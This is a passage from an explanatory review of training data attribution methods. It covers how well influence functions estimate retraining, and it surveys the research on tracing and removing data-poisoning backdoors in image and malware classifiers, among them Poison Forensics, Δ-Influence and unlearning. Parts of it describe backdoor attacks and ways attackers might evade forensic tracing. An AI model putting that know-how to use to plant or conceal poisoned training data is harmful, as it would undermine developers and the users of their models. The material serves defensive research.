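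|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The decline with size is clear, but each figure comes from 40 retrained models, so chance alone can move it by about 0.15. The finding about weight decay is less general than the Iris test suggests. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 scored 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it. On the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries, and it dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues tested training images with middling scores instead of the top ones.

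On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs and a ResNet50, Basu and colleagues found that the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they tried. Probably no method could have done well on that test. When they trained the original model for the same two extra passes without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68, and the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million is unlikely to show up against a change that large. They suggest removing groups of images instead.

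### Problems with the comparison

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network, because Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. They found that the strongest curvature still rose with the size of the network, but width and depth had no significant effect on the correlation.

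This is weaker evidence than it looks. Epifano and colleagues computed the scores from the last layer's gradients and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers held fixed, the last layer amounts to a logistic regression, which comes close to meeting the assumptions behind influence functions, so depth had little chance to make the scores less accurate. Their results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 also agreed with those of Basu and colleagues, with a significant correlation only for a small network trained on the digits.

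Epifano and colleagues also object to the test itself. Rank correlation ignores the size of an effect, and they show two cases that both score about 0.85, although the estimates match the true changes in one and are far off in the other. This matters little to someone searching for poison, who only needs to know which examples to check first. The objection to the retraining step is more serious. When they removed a digit image and continued training, the loss on the query jumped around, which suggests that the network had left the minimum it started from. The measured "true" influence would then include changes unrelated to the missing image. They conclude that such tests can't show the scores to be wrong, but by the same reasoning the tests can't show them to be right.

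### What the formula estimates on a neural network

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues accept that influence functions disagree with retraining. They argue that the formula accurately estimates the proximal Bregman response function instead. To find the effect of removing an example, this function starts from the trained model and looks for the parameters that minimise

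average mismatch with the trained model's outputs − (1/n) × (loss on the removed example) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the trained parameters)

The mismatch is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus both the loss at the old output and the change predicted from the slope at the old output. For squared loss, this is the squared difference between the two outputs, so it does not depend on the label. For the usual classification loss, minimising it has the same effect as training the model on its own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. Subtracting the loss on the removed example pushes the model to do worse on that example, while the first and last terms limit other changes to the model.

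Both of those terms are zero at the trained parameters and positive or zero elsewhere, so the trained parameters are a minimum before anything is removed, even if training stopped early. The original derivation needed to start from such a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is undefined on networks whose Hessian can't be inverted. With the damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, the formula gives the exact rate of change of this new function rather than a rough version of the old one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents the new function as a way around the original method's poor results in practice.

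The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 show how far the possible questions can diverge. Suppose training starts from an output of 0 and stops early at 3, before it reaches the mean of 4. There are several ways to ask what removing the 10 would do:

| Procedure | New output | Change from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Train again from 0 without the 10, for the same number of steps | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Continue from 3 without the 10 until the output settles | 2 | −1 |
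| Proximal Bregman response function, no damping | 0.67 | −2.33 |
| Influence function | 1.25 | −1.75 |

If training had continued with the 10 still in the data, the output would have risen to 4. The second row therefore combines a rise of 1 from the extra training with a fall of 2 from the removal. The third row leaves out the extra training. The influence function is a straight-line estimate of the third row, and the two differ widely here only because there are four data points. With n points, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the full change.

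### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues divided the difference between an influence estimate and the result of retraining from scratch into five parts. They removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data.

| Part | Where it comes from | Small network, clothing pictures | ResNet-20, digits | Small language model |
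|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Continuing from the trained parameters instead of starting again | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Damping, which holds the parameters near their trained values | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | Holding the outputs still instead of training further | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | Using a straight line to estimate the response function | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
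| Solver error | An inexact inverse of the curvature matrix | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, all five parts were zero to three decimal places. On the neural networks, the first three parts accounted for nearly all of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues call these three "gaps" because they are differences between the answers to different questions, and they call only the last two "errors". Even on the language model, the two errors made up only about 5% of the total.

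Basu and colleagues had found that continued training and training from scratch gave similar results, so they used continued training, which is quicker. The warm-start gaps in the table suggest that the results often differ greatly. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts, although weight decay reduced them all, in line with the earlier paper.

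For ResNet-20 on the digits, the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining from scratch was −0.06. It was 0.09 for continued training and 0.76 for the response function. VGG13 showed the same pattern, with −0.07, −0.51 and 0.77. Using twenty random examples makes the test harsh, because most of them probably have almost no effect on any given query. Basu and colleagues had instead picked the 40 highest-scoring examples. The agreement with the response function is also less impressive than agreement with retraining would be, because Bae and colleagues built that function around what the formula calculates. It shows that the arithmetic is sound, but not whether the formula calculates the quantity an investigator needs.

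They also tried a kind of retraining closer to the formula. They continued training twice, with and without the example, and took the difference, which cancels most of the effect of the extra training. Across four small data sets, the influence estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with this difference, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary continued training.

### Why a small adjustment keeps the backdoor

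For poison, the difference between the response function and retraining from scratch matters a great deal. Suppose an investigator removes all 500 stickered stop signs at once, and the trained model labels each of them "speed limit" with probability 0.9999. In the response function, the mismatch term for each removed example cancels its subtracted loss, except for a constant push proportional to the slope of the loss. At that probability the slope is about 0.0001, so unless the damping is extremely weak, the model hardly changes and still calls a stickered stop sign a speed limit. The remaining data doesn't correct this, because the clean images carry no stickers. A model trained from scratch without the 500 images would never have learned to link the sticker to that label.

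This argument follows from the formula, but Bae and colleagues did not test a backdoor. If it is right, the low scores that fitted poison receives are accurate estimates of how the trained model would adjust, whereas a defender wants to know what a new model would have learned. GAS divides by the gradient's length, which gives up on estimating the adjustment in order to get a more useful ranking.

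Mislabelled examples are easier to find. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of handwritten digits and ranked the training examples by self-influence. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, whether they computed the response function by optimisation or approximated it with influence functions. When the rest of the data contradicts a wrong label, the example stays hard to fit, so its gradient tends to stay large.

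### Random variation between training runs

The tests above treat the result of retraining as the correct answer, although that result varies between runs. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how often the effect of removing one example can be distinguished from this variation. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on 150 handwritten digits and another on 500 CIFAR-10 images, then retrained each without individual images. For each version of the data, they collected 50 models, the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. They used a t-test to check whether the average change in loss on each test image differed from zero.

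When the ten runs began from different random parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 on the digits and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. A p-value of 0.69 means that if the removed image had no effect, chance would still produce a change at least as large as the one observed 69% of the time. When the runs shared their starting parameters and differed only in the order of the examples, the averages were 0.025 and 0.49. The CIFAR-10 experiment used only 500 training images, a hundredth of the full training set, so the effect of a single image is probably even harder to detect in normal use.

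A few pairs of training and test images did show a clear effect in every run, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. The scores also varied between runs. The cosine between two gradients, which GAS uses, varied less than the plain dot product, with an average p-value of 0.36 against 0.59 on CIFAR-10 when the starting parameters varied. This consistency does not necessarily mean that the cosine is more accurate.

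Averaging over training runs can hide some effects. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the spread of outputs across training runs depends on the data. They found training examples that drastically changed this spread without necessarily changing the average. Poison that works in only some runs could behave partly like this, and a developer who deploys one model might get one from an affected run. In their framework, influence functions are a limiting case of unrolling, and this result does not require a bowl-shaped loss. This gives the method a second justification on deep networks, alongside the one from Bae and colleagues.

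### A group is easier to detect than a single example

Suppose removing one example changes the loss on a query by 0.001, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Estimating that change with a standard error half its size would take about 80,000 models trained with the example and 80,000 without it. Now suppose removing all 500 stickered stop signs lowers the probability of "speed limit" from 0.95 to 0.05. The loss for that label rises from 0.05 to 3.0, an increase of about thirty standard deviations, so one model of each kind is enough to detect the change.

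Retraining can therefore confirm that a group of poisoned examples caused an error, even where it can't measure the influence of any one of them. Predicting the size of a group's effect by adding up its members' scores is much harder. On convex models the sum is usually too small, and on deep networks it doesn't even rank groups reliably. For a ResNet18 trained on handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues found correlations of 0.01 to 0.21 between predicted and actual effects across group sizes. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.18. When Bae and colleagues removed 10% to 90% of the training data, the linearisation error and the warm-start gap both grew with the amount removed.

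An investigator can find the poison without those sizes, as long as the poisoned examples rank above most of the clean ones. If the 40 top-ranked images are all poisoned and have nearly the same influence, their order is close to random, and the rank correlation between their scores and their true effects could be near zero. The test that Basu and colleagues used would count this as a failure, although precision is 100%.

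The reverse can also happen. In the comparison by Tailor and colleagues, TRAK did well on ordinary queries but performed near chance on the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a method finds poison.

### Better inverse-Hessian products

The solver error was small in the experiments by Bae and colleagues, but they ran LiSSA for 5,000 to 10,000 steps, repeated five times. Few investigators have the computing power to do that for a large model, and EK-FAC, the usual substitute, has errors that more computing will not reduce. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called ASTRA. It uses LiSSA's repeated updates but multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, so that the estimate no longer converges more slowly in flat directions than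 in steep ones.

In the earlier example, the query gradient is 1 and the true curvature is 0.01, so the correct answer is 100, but plain LiSSA reaches only about 64 after a hundred steps. If EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 0.012, its answer is 1/0.012, or about 83, and EK-FAC does not refine it further. ASTRA's first step also gives 83. Multiplying 83 by the true curvature gives 0.83, which is 0.17 short of the gradient, so the second step adds 0.17/0.012 and brings the estimate to 97. The third step gives 99.5. In a real network, each step measures the curvature on a random batch, which adds noise, and ASTRA takes hundreds of steps for each query.

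Wang and colleagues tested the scores with the LDS. ASTRA reached about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. The biggest gain was on a convolutional network, the type used in most of the image experiments above. Averaged ASTRA scored 0.6 on it, compared with 0.25 for influence functions with EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues found that the flat directions, which a shortened LiSSA run suppresses, are essential for good estimates. ASTRA can also supply the inverse for SOURCE.

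These results are consistent with the small solver errors that Bae and colleagues measured, because the two papers made different comparisons. Bae and colleagues removed one example and compared individual networks, so the warm-start gap was much larger than the other errors. The LDS removes half of the data and averages several models per subset. This cancels much of the variation between runs, so the effect of a better inverse can be seen. Neither paper tested poisoned data. Once the model has fitted a poisoned example, that example's gradient is almost zero, so a better inverse may do little to improve its score.

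### Theory, approximation and test

Some of the failures come from the theory, so a better solver won't fix them. An estimate built around one trained model can't describe a new run that ends at different weights. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run with the random choices fixed, reached an LDS of 0.96 after random removals. For small removals, then, the straight-line extrapolation seems to be a smaller problem than starting from the finished model. Both problems apply to large groups of similar examples, such as the images behind a backdoor.

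Approximating the inverse Hessian causes another part of the error, which more computation can reduce. The gap between 0.25 and 0.6 on the convolutional network shows how large this part can be. Computing influence functions on only the last layer, or stopping a LiSSA run early, causes the same kind of error.

Other low scores are caused by the test itself. With 1.2 million training images, removing one image has an effect far smaller than the noise, so a correlation below 0.15 would be likely even for a perfect estimate. Rank correlation over 40 examples is also noisy, and it measures an ordering that a search for poisoned examples doesn't need. The same family of methods can therefore score near zero against leave-one-out retraining and 0.5 on the LDS without either measurement being wrong.

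None of these tests includes anyone trying to distort the scores. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that when several organisations train a model together, one participant can substantially inflate the credit it receives while the model's accuracy holds steady. Their scores rate participants rather than single examples, but the result shows that good accuracy on a model's ordinary task does not mean its attribution scores are sound.

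## Once a failure has been seen, can the poison be found and its effect removed?

An investigator who has seen a model fail can use even unreliable attribution scores, because retraining will show whether they identified the right examples. Starting from one bad prediction, the investigator ranks the training examples or sorts them into groups, deletes the suspects, trains a new model on the remaining data and runs the failed input again. If the new model gets it right, the deleted examples probably included the ones that caused the failure. Records of where those examples came from may lead to a dishonest supplier or a hacked server.

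*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for poison as digital forensics, in which security staff trace an intrusion to its source after it has succeeded. The investigator has the model, the training program, all the training data, the exact input on which the model failed and its wrong answer. The attacker may have supplied up to half of the data but had no access to the rest of the training process. The method needs very high precision because its result could lead to someone being accused.

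Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on a patch attack on CIFAR-10, and precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation was still running after 15 days on four GPUs. They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect.

### Removing one group at a time

Poison Forensics instead asks a yes-or-no question about whole groups of training examples: does the failure depend on this group? It computes the loss on the failed input as if the attacker's label were correct, and counts a group as clean if

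loss after removing the group ≤ loss with all the data

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and we test a group of 30,000 clean images by removing it. Poison then makes up 25% of the data instead of 10%, so the model should be at least as sure of the attacker's label as before. Shan and colleagues prove the converse for a learner that finds the best possible model, showing that if the expected loss on attacked inputs doesn't rise, the share of poison in the remaining data has not fallen. Their proof for finite samples assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, but the measured differences are large. In the CIFAR-10 patch attack, the average loss with all the data was 0.09, a probability of about 0.91 for the attacker's label. It fell to 0.02 after they removed a clean group and rose to 6.91, a probability of about 0.001, after they removed a poisoned one.

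To form the groups, the program gives every training example the same artificial label, which assigns equal probability to all classes, and computes the gradient of the resulting loss with respect to the last layer's weights. It then divides the examples into two clusters by the similarity of their gradients. The artificial label avoids the low-loss penalty because an example's gradient stays large even when its real loss is small. With ten classes, if the model fits an example almost perfectly, the slope of the artificial loss is about 0.9 for the predicted class's score and −0.1 for each of the others.

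Retraining to test each cluster would take too long, so the program fine-tunes the existing model to assign equal probability to every label on the cluster under test and to predict the usual labels on everything else. This affects the model much more strongly than leaving the cluster out of further training, which would probably change little once the model has fitted the poison. If the loss on the failed input doesn't rise, the program marks the cluster as clean and divides the remaining examples again. When it can't discard any more, it flags the examples that are left.

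Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and data set, with 1,000 failed predictions for each.

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Yellow square | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Optimised patch | 2.6 million photographs of faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| A pair of eyeglasses | 762 photographs of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
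| Polytope poisons, correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Polytope poisons, correct labels | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Altered file features, correct labels | 600,000 software files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The clean-label attacks took more rounds of clustering to trace because their poisons lie closer to the clean data. On CIFAR-10, the polytope attack took 10.7 rounds on average, compared with 3.2 for the yellow square. The poisons that the method missed seem to have had less effect than the others. When Shan and colleagues removed only the eyeglass photographs that the trace had missed and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by 0.08%. Removing the same number of random poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02%.

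In the attacks with false labels, a tenth of the training data was poisoned by default, which makes the poison easier to find. Spectral signatures, an older method that flags examples whose internal representations stand out within their class, also reached 95.3% precision on the CIFAR-10 patch attack in the same tests. Li and colleagues measured 3.6% for that method on a CIFAR-10 patch attack with 1% poison, so precision figures from the two papers are not comparable. Li and colleagues did not include Poison Forensics in their comparison. Poison Forensics seems to work on a wider range of attacks than older methods, since the precision of spectral signatures fell to 43.2% on the eyeglasses and 2.1% on the software files.

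The method can also help show whether poison caused a failure. An ordinary mistake depends on the model's knowledge in general, so removing either of the first two clusters should affect it. If the program can't discard a cluster in the first round, it rules out poison as the cause. Shan and colleagues tested this on ordinary errors and on inputs altered to fool a clean model, using 100 of each kind per data set, and the program never wrongly identified poison as the cause.

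### Attackers who expect an investigation

Poison Forensics works only if its clustering keeps the poison together. If the poisoned images were split evenly between two clusters, removing either cluster could leave enough poison to keep the backdoor working, and both would then look clean. Shan and colleagues tested this evasion, assuming an attacker who knew the training data and every detail of the tracing method. They altered the poisons of the face-recognition attack to push them into two groups. The poisons could be separated only to a limited extent, probably because they all served the same purpose, and precision and recall stayed above 96%.

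Making the poisons' gradients resemble those of clean images weakened the attack before it defeated the trace. In one test, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the trace's precision was still 95.9%. Adding 10,000 harmless images to fill the gap between poison and clean data cut the success rate to 21%, but precision only to 94.1%. Shan and colleagues designed these attacks against their own system, and other attackers may find better ones. The researchers also warn that someone could craft a failure so that the trace leads to an innocent supplier, and they want a person to confirm any accusation.

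Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, criticise the fine-tuning step because it differs significantly from real removal, a difference they argue an attacker can exploit. They study models that several organisations train jointly, using cryptography to keep each one's data private, so an investigator needs to know which organisation supplied the poison. An earlier method tests each organisation by unlearning its data. Rose and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, this test fails even with exact removal if two organisations hold copies of the same poison.

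UTrace instead measures how closely each example's gradient matches that of the failed prediction, much as TracIn and GAS do. It combines the scores of each owner's most relevant examples, because averaging over thousands would hide a few poisons. It saves compressed gradients during training, so a failure can be investigated even after the owners have deleted their data. Rose and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on images, text and malware, and report that it still works when the attacker spreads the poison over several owners. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and share only model updates.

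### Scores that collapse when the input changes

Δ-Influence (Li and colleagues, final version 2026) goes back to scoring individual examples and looks at how each score changes when the investigator alters the failed input. The reasoning is that poisoned examples support a specific link between the attacked input and the attacker's label, so breaking that link should sharply lower their scores and affect the scores of clean examples less regularly.

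The procedure has three steps:

1. Score every training example with influence functions (EK-FAC), using the failed input and the wrong label that the model gave it.
2. Give the input a random label, alter the image in a random way, such as blurring, rotating or inverting it, and compute the scores again. Repeat this with other random changes.
3. Flag a training example if its score drops by more than a set threshold under all, or nearly all, of the changes. One exception usually works well.

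The effect of the label change can be worked out exactly. Suppose the network gives the stickered stop sign probabilities of 0.95 for "speed limit", 0.04 for "stop" and 0.01 for "warning". The slope of the loss with respect to each class score is the probability of that class, minus 1 for the class used as the label:

| Label used | Speed limit | Stop | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (the model's answer) | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
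| Warning (random replacement) | 0.95 | 0.04 | −0.99 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The probabilities cancel in the difference, leaving the slope of the margin, which is the speed-limit score minus the warning score. With the sign convention used here, changing only the label therefore estimates how removing a training example would change that margin. The estimate is negative for a stickered stop sign, because removing it weakens the wrong answer. It is also negative for many ordinary photographs of speed-limit signs, because they support the speed-limit score against any other class, so the label change alone probably flags many of those too.

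Li and colleagues tested label and image changes separately and together on the CIFAR-10 patch attack. Changing only the label reached 97.5% recall but 4.0% precision, and changing only the image reached 68.9% recall and 14.4% precision. Changing both gave higher recall and precision than changing either one alone.

Counting how often a score drops also helps because the size of each drop matters less. A fitted poisoned example has a short gradient, so its score can fall only a little, but with a threshold of zero any fall counts. Li and colleagues say that starting with a threshold of zero is generally effective. If a clean example's score were equally likely to rise or fall under each of ten changes, independently, it would fall at least nine times with probability 11/1,024, or about 1%. False-alarm rates on CIFAR-10 were higher, between 4% and 7%, presumably because the changes do not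 act independently.

### Six attacks removed out of six

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked each data set with the BadNets patch, the frequency trigger and Witches' Brew. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.25% of CIFAR-100, except that the patch needed 0.7% of CIFAR-100 to work. They gave one failed prediction to each method that could use one, deleted the examples each method flagged, retrained, and averaged the results over three runs. The baselines were EK-FAC scores with a simple threshold, TRAK, and three methods that do not use attribution: spectral signatures; activation clustering, which groups each class's internal representations and flags a small group; and a detector trained to recognise frequency traces of triggers.

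Δ-Influence reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in all six settings. The next best methods, activation clustering and plain EK-FAC, did so in three. The table gives precision and recall on CIFAR-10, where each attack had 500 poisoned images.

| Method | Frequency trigger: precision / recall | Witches' Brew: precision / recall | Patch: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-Influence | 13.3% / 100% | 3.3% / 19.4% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
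| EK-FAC | 2.9% / 100% | 0.8% / 17.4% | 2.8% / 67.1% |
| TRAK | 1.4% / 70.6% | 1.0% / 49.8% | 1.9% / 93.6% |
| Activation clustering | 2.2% / 99.1% | 2.1% / 93.4% | 2.2% / 94.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 1.3% / 88.3% | 1.4% / 96.8% | 3.6% / 88.3% |
| Frequency detector | 0.4% / 3.2% | 10.2% / 93.6% | 8.0% / 72.3% |

Much of the high recall in the table comes from flagging a large part of the training set. Activation clustering caught 99.1% of the frequency poison at 2.2% precision by flagging about 22,500 of the 50,000 images. EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 and spectral signatures about 34,000. Retraining on the remaining images may well remove the attack, but the model loses accuracy.

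Δ-Influence flagged about 3,760 images to catch the 500 frequency poisons, so about 3,260 of the flagged images were clean. Retraining without the flagged images barely changed the network's accuracy, but the list is far too imprecise for accusing a supplier, which was the purpose of Poison Forensics.

Li and colleagues also tuned every method's threshold on a small validation set by how well it balanced detection against false alarms, which requires knowing which examples are poisoned. A real investigator wouldn't know this and could only try several thresholds, retrain for each, and see which removes the failure.

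On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger photographs, Li and colleagues poisoned more of the training data, up to about a tenth of it. Δ-Influence again removed all three attacks. Plain EK-FAC did too, but it flagged more clean images, which lowered the model's accuracy. For the patch attack, the table shows what happened when they started from more than one failed prediction:

| Method | Failed predictions used | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after retraining |
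|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 1 | 22.1% | 99.1% | 68.7% |
| EK-FAC with counting | 10 | 48.9% | 97.2% | 77.8% |
| Δ-Influence | 1 | 49.0% | 100% | 79.7% |
| Δ-Influence | 10 | 67.2% | 100% | 79.9% |

The second row shows the results of applying the counting rule to ten failed predictions instead of altered copies of one. Its precision is almost the same as that of Δ-Influence with a single failure. The results were also close for the frequency trigger, at 24.2% for the counting rule with ten failures and 25.8% for Δ-Influence with one. Much of the advantage of Δ-Influence may therefore come from combining several noisy scores, which an investigator with many failed predictions can do without altering any of them. Tracing one of the ImageNette attacks took about half an hour on one modern GPU.

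### Finding a fifth of the poison can be enough

Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images in the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, and the area under its ROC curve was 0.38, which is worse than random ranking. But after Li and colleagues deleted the flagged images and retrained, the attack success rate was 0%. When they instead deleted the other 403 poisoned images and kept the 97, the attack still worked every time. On CIFAR-100, where Δ-Influence detected 62.4% of the poison, deleting the flagged images also brought the success rate to 0%, and deleting only the undetected poison left it at 100%.

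Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the altered images make Witches' Brew work, and that their method finds those. This is consistent with Shan and colleagues' finding that the missed eyeglass photographs hardly mattered. But deleting the flagged set also removed about 2,800 clean images, while the reverse test deleted only poisoned ones. Some of those clean images may have helped the attack, for example by resembling the target. Deleting only the 97 poisoned images in the flagged set would have shown whether removing them was enough to stop the attack.

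The choice of query mattered greatly for this attack. An investigator who has already found one poisoned training image might use it as the query instead of the failed prediction. When Li and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found 8.4% of the poison and the attack still worked every time. On CIFAR-100, it found 84.0% of the poison, more than with the failed prediction, and removed the attack. Li and colleagues explain the unreliable results by noting that the poisoned images change the answer on the target together, while the influence of one on another is weaker and less clear. With patches and frequency triggers, a poisoned training image can also work as the query because it carries the same mark as the attacked inputs, but an investigator usually doesn't know which kind of attack it was.

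### How much of the poison has to go

Backdoors triggered by a visible patch still work after most of the poisoned examples are deleted and the model is retrained. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study a developer who has checked a random sample of the data by hand and so knows only part of the poison. They added a small white mark to 500 CIFAR-10 images, gave them a false label, and deleted between 10% and 100% of them before retraining. Deleting less than 80% brought no improvement. The remaining 100 or so poisoned images, 0.2% of the data, were enough for the network to learn to give marked images the false label. The results were similar when they poisoned 0.2% or 2% of the training set.

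They also ran the experiment with mislabelled data, swapping the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10. This time the retrained model improved steadily as they deleted more of the mislabelled images. Each deletion helps because the remaining mislabelled cats compete with correctly labelled ones, whereas nothing in the clean data competes with the rule that a white mark means class zero.

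The recall required thus depends on the attack. According to Li and colleagues, stopping a frequency trigger requires removing nearly all of its poison, and they think researchers should test on it for that reason. Stopping the patch requires removing most of the poison, and stopping Witches' Brew may require removing only the right fifth. An investigator who doesn't know the attack can't tell from a method's recall on past attacks whether it will find enough of the poison.

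If deletion misses some poisons and the retrained model still makes the error, the investigator could also repeat the trace, using that error as a new query to score the remaining data. With 100 poisons left instead of 500, each may matter more, but precision falls because they are rarer.

### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

Training a large model again can take months of computing, so developers would rather repair the one they have. Machine unlearning methods alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers developed most of them for privacy, where a person asks for their data to be deleted and the developer knows exactly which examples to forget. In that case, retraining without those examples is ideal, and unlearning tries to approximate the result with less computing. Goel and colleagues point out that retraining is not ideal when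 some poison remains undetected, because the model learns the attack again from what is left.

The study compared retraining with four methods that need less computation. Continued training trains the model further on the unflagged data and relies on it to forget the flagged examples. SCRUB pushes the model away from its old answers on the flagged examples while preserving its answers on the others. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the flagged examples than for the rest of the data. Bad teaching (BadT) trains the model to imitate a random, untrained network on the flagged examples.

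Goel and colleagues gave each method only part of the poison and no clean images. Li and colleagues later tested the same methods on the output of Δ-Influence, which contains many clean images and, for the two triggers, nearly all the poison. Goel and colleagues measured the times on an older GPU.

| Method | Minutes | With only part of the patch poison flagged | With the output of Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
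| Retraining | 49.9 | Backdoor stays until about 80% is flagged | Removes the attack, accuracy holds |
| Continued training | 10.5 | Backdoor stays until most is flagged | Removes the attack, accuracy holds |
| SCRUB | 16.9 | Poor, though better than continued training | Removes the attack, accuracy drops |
| SSD | 1.8 | Removes the backdoor with 10% flagged, accuracy drops | Removes the attack, accuracy drops |
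| BadT | 33.2 | Poor | Fails |

The results differ because one test leaves some poison in the data, while the other includes many clean images in the flagged set. In the first test, continued training keeps reinforcing the remaining poison, but SSD can still find the weights that link the mark to the false label. In the second, SCRUB and SSD damage what the model learned from the clean images, while continued training loses little because it only misses a few thousand photographs.

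SSD's success with a tenth of the poison is the most encouraging result, but SSD also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by almost nine percentage points, from 90.5%, and did not remove the effect of swapping cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues examined the weights to explain why SSD worked only on the patch. For the patch, a few weights mattered up to about 800 times as much for the poisoned images as for the rest, while for the swapped labels no weight mattered more than 200 times as much. The backdoor depends on a small number of weights that SSD can shrink, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs is spread across the network. SSD is also very sensitive to its settings, and Goel and colleagues report the best result from a wide search.

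The number of classes can change which method works. On medical images with only two labels, SCRUB worked well even when little of the poison had been flagged, because pushing the model away from the wrong label leaves only the right one.

In a broader test, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found that practical unlearning methods for deep networks failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning. They describe the methods as not yet "ready for prime time" and of limited benefit over retraining. According to Li and colleagues, that paper found Witches' Brew especially hard to unlearn, even for a developer who knew every poisoned image. This is consistent with the finding that deleting a fifth of the poison ends the attack, because Li and colleagues retrained the network from scratch in that test. Continued training took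 about a fifth as long as retraining in the comparison above, so a developer could try it first and retrain if the failure remains.

### Checking that the failure has gone

Experimenters know the trigger and can try it on thousands of test images, but an investigator may have only the one input that failed. The repaired model may get that input right for reasons other than a successful removal. If an attack works in only 70% of training runs, retraining on the full poisoned data would seem to fix the failure three times in ten. At that rate, three retrained models would all get the input right by chance only about 3% of the time. Training a few models with the suspected examples left in would show how often the failure recurs without any removal.

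Deleting thousands of examples can change a borderline prediction for reasons unrelated to poison. As a control, the investigator can delete the same number of randomly chosen examples and retrain. Recording the probability the model assigns to the attacker's label also helps, because deleting only some of the poison may lower it without correcting the prediction.

A successful check covers only the attack that caused the failure. Shan and colleagues state explicitly that if several attackers have independently poisoned the same data, their system looks only for the poison behind the observed error. The other backdoors would stay in the model until someone observes the errors they cause.

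## Can poison be found before anyone has seen a failure?

When nobody has seen a failed prediction, a defender can still compute influence scores using other queries. The training examples can be queries, because a model with a backdoor also gives the poisoned images among them the attacker's label. The inputs a deployed model receives can also be queries, if some of them may be unnoticed attacks. Either way, without a known error to trace, the defender has to assume something about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones.

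### Ranking by self-influence

Self-influence is the simplest way to screen a training set because it uses each example as its own query. It works well for finding wrong labels, as Garima and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The rest of the data conflicts with a wrong label, so the example's gradient tends to stay large.

Self-influence is less likely to reveal backdoors. The 500 stickered stop signs reinforce one another, so the network soon fits them almost perfectly. An ordinary attribution score multiplies the training example's gradient by the query's, but self-influence multiplies the training example's gradient by itself, so the loss slope is squared and the low-loss penalty applies twice. In the earlier comparison of two examples that a model fits with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9999, the better-fitted one got about a thousandth of the other's ordinary score, and its self-influence would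 be about a millionth of the other's.

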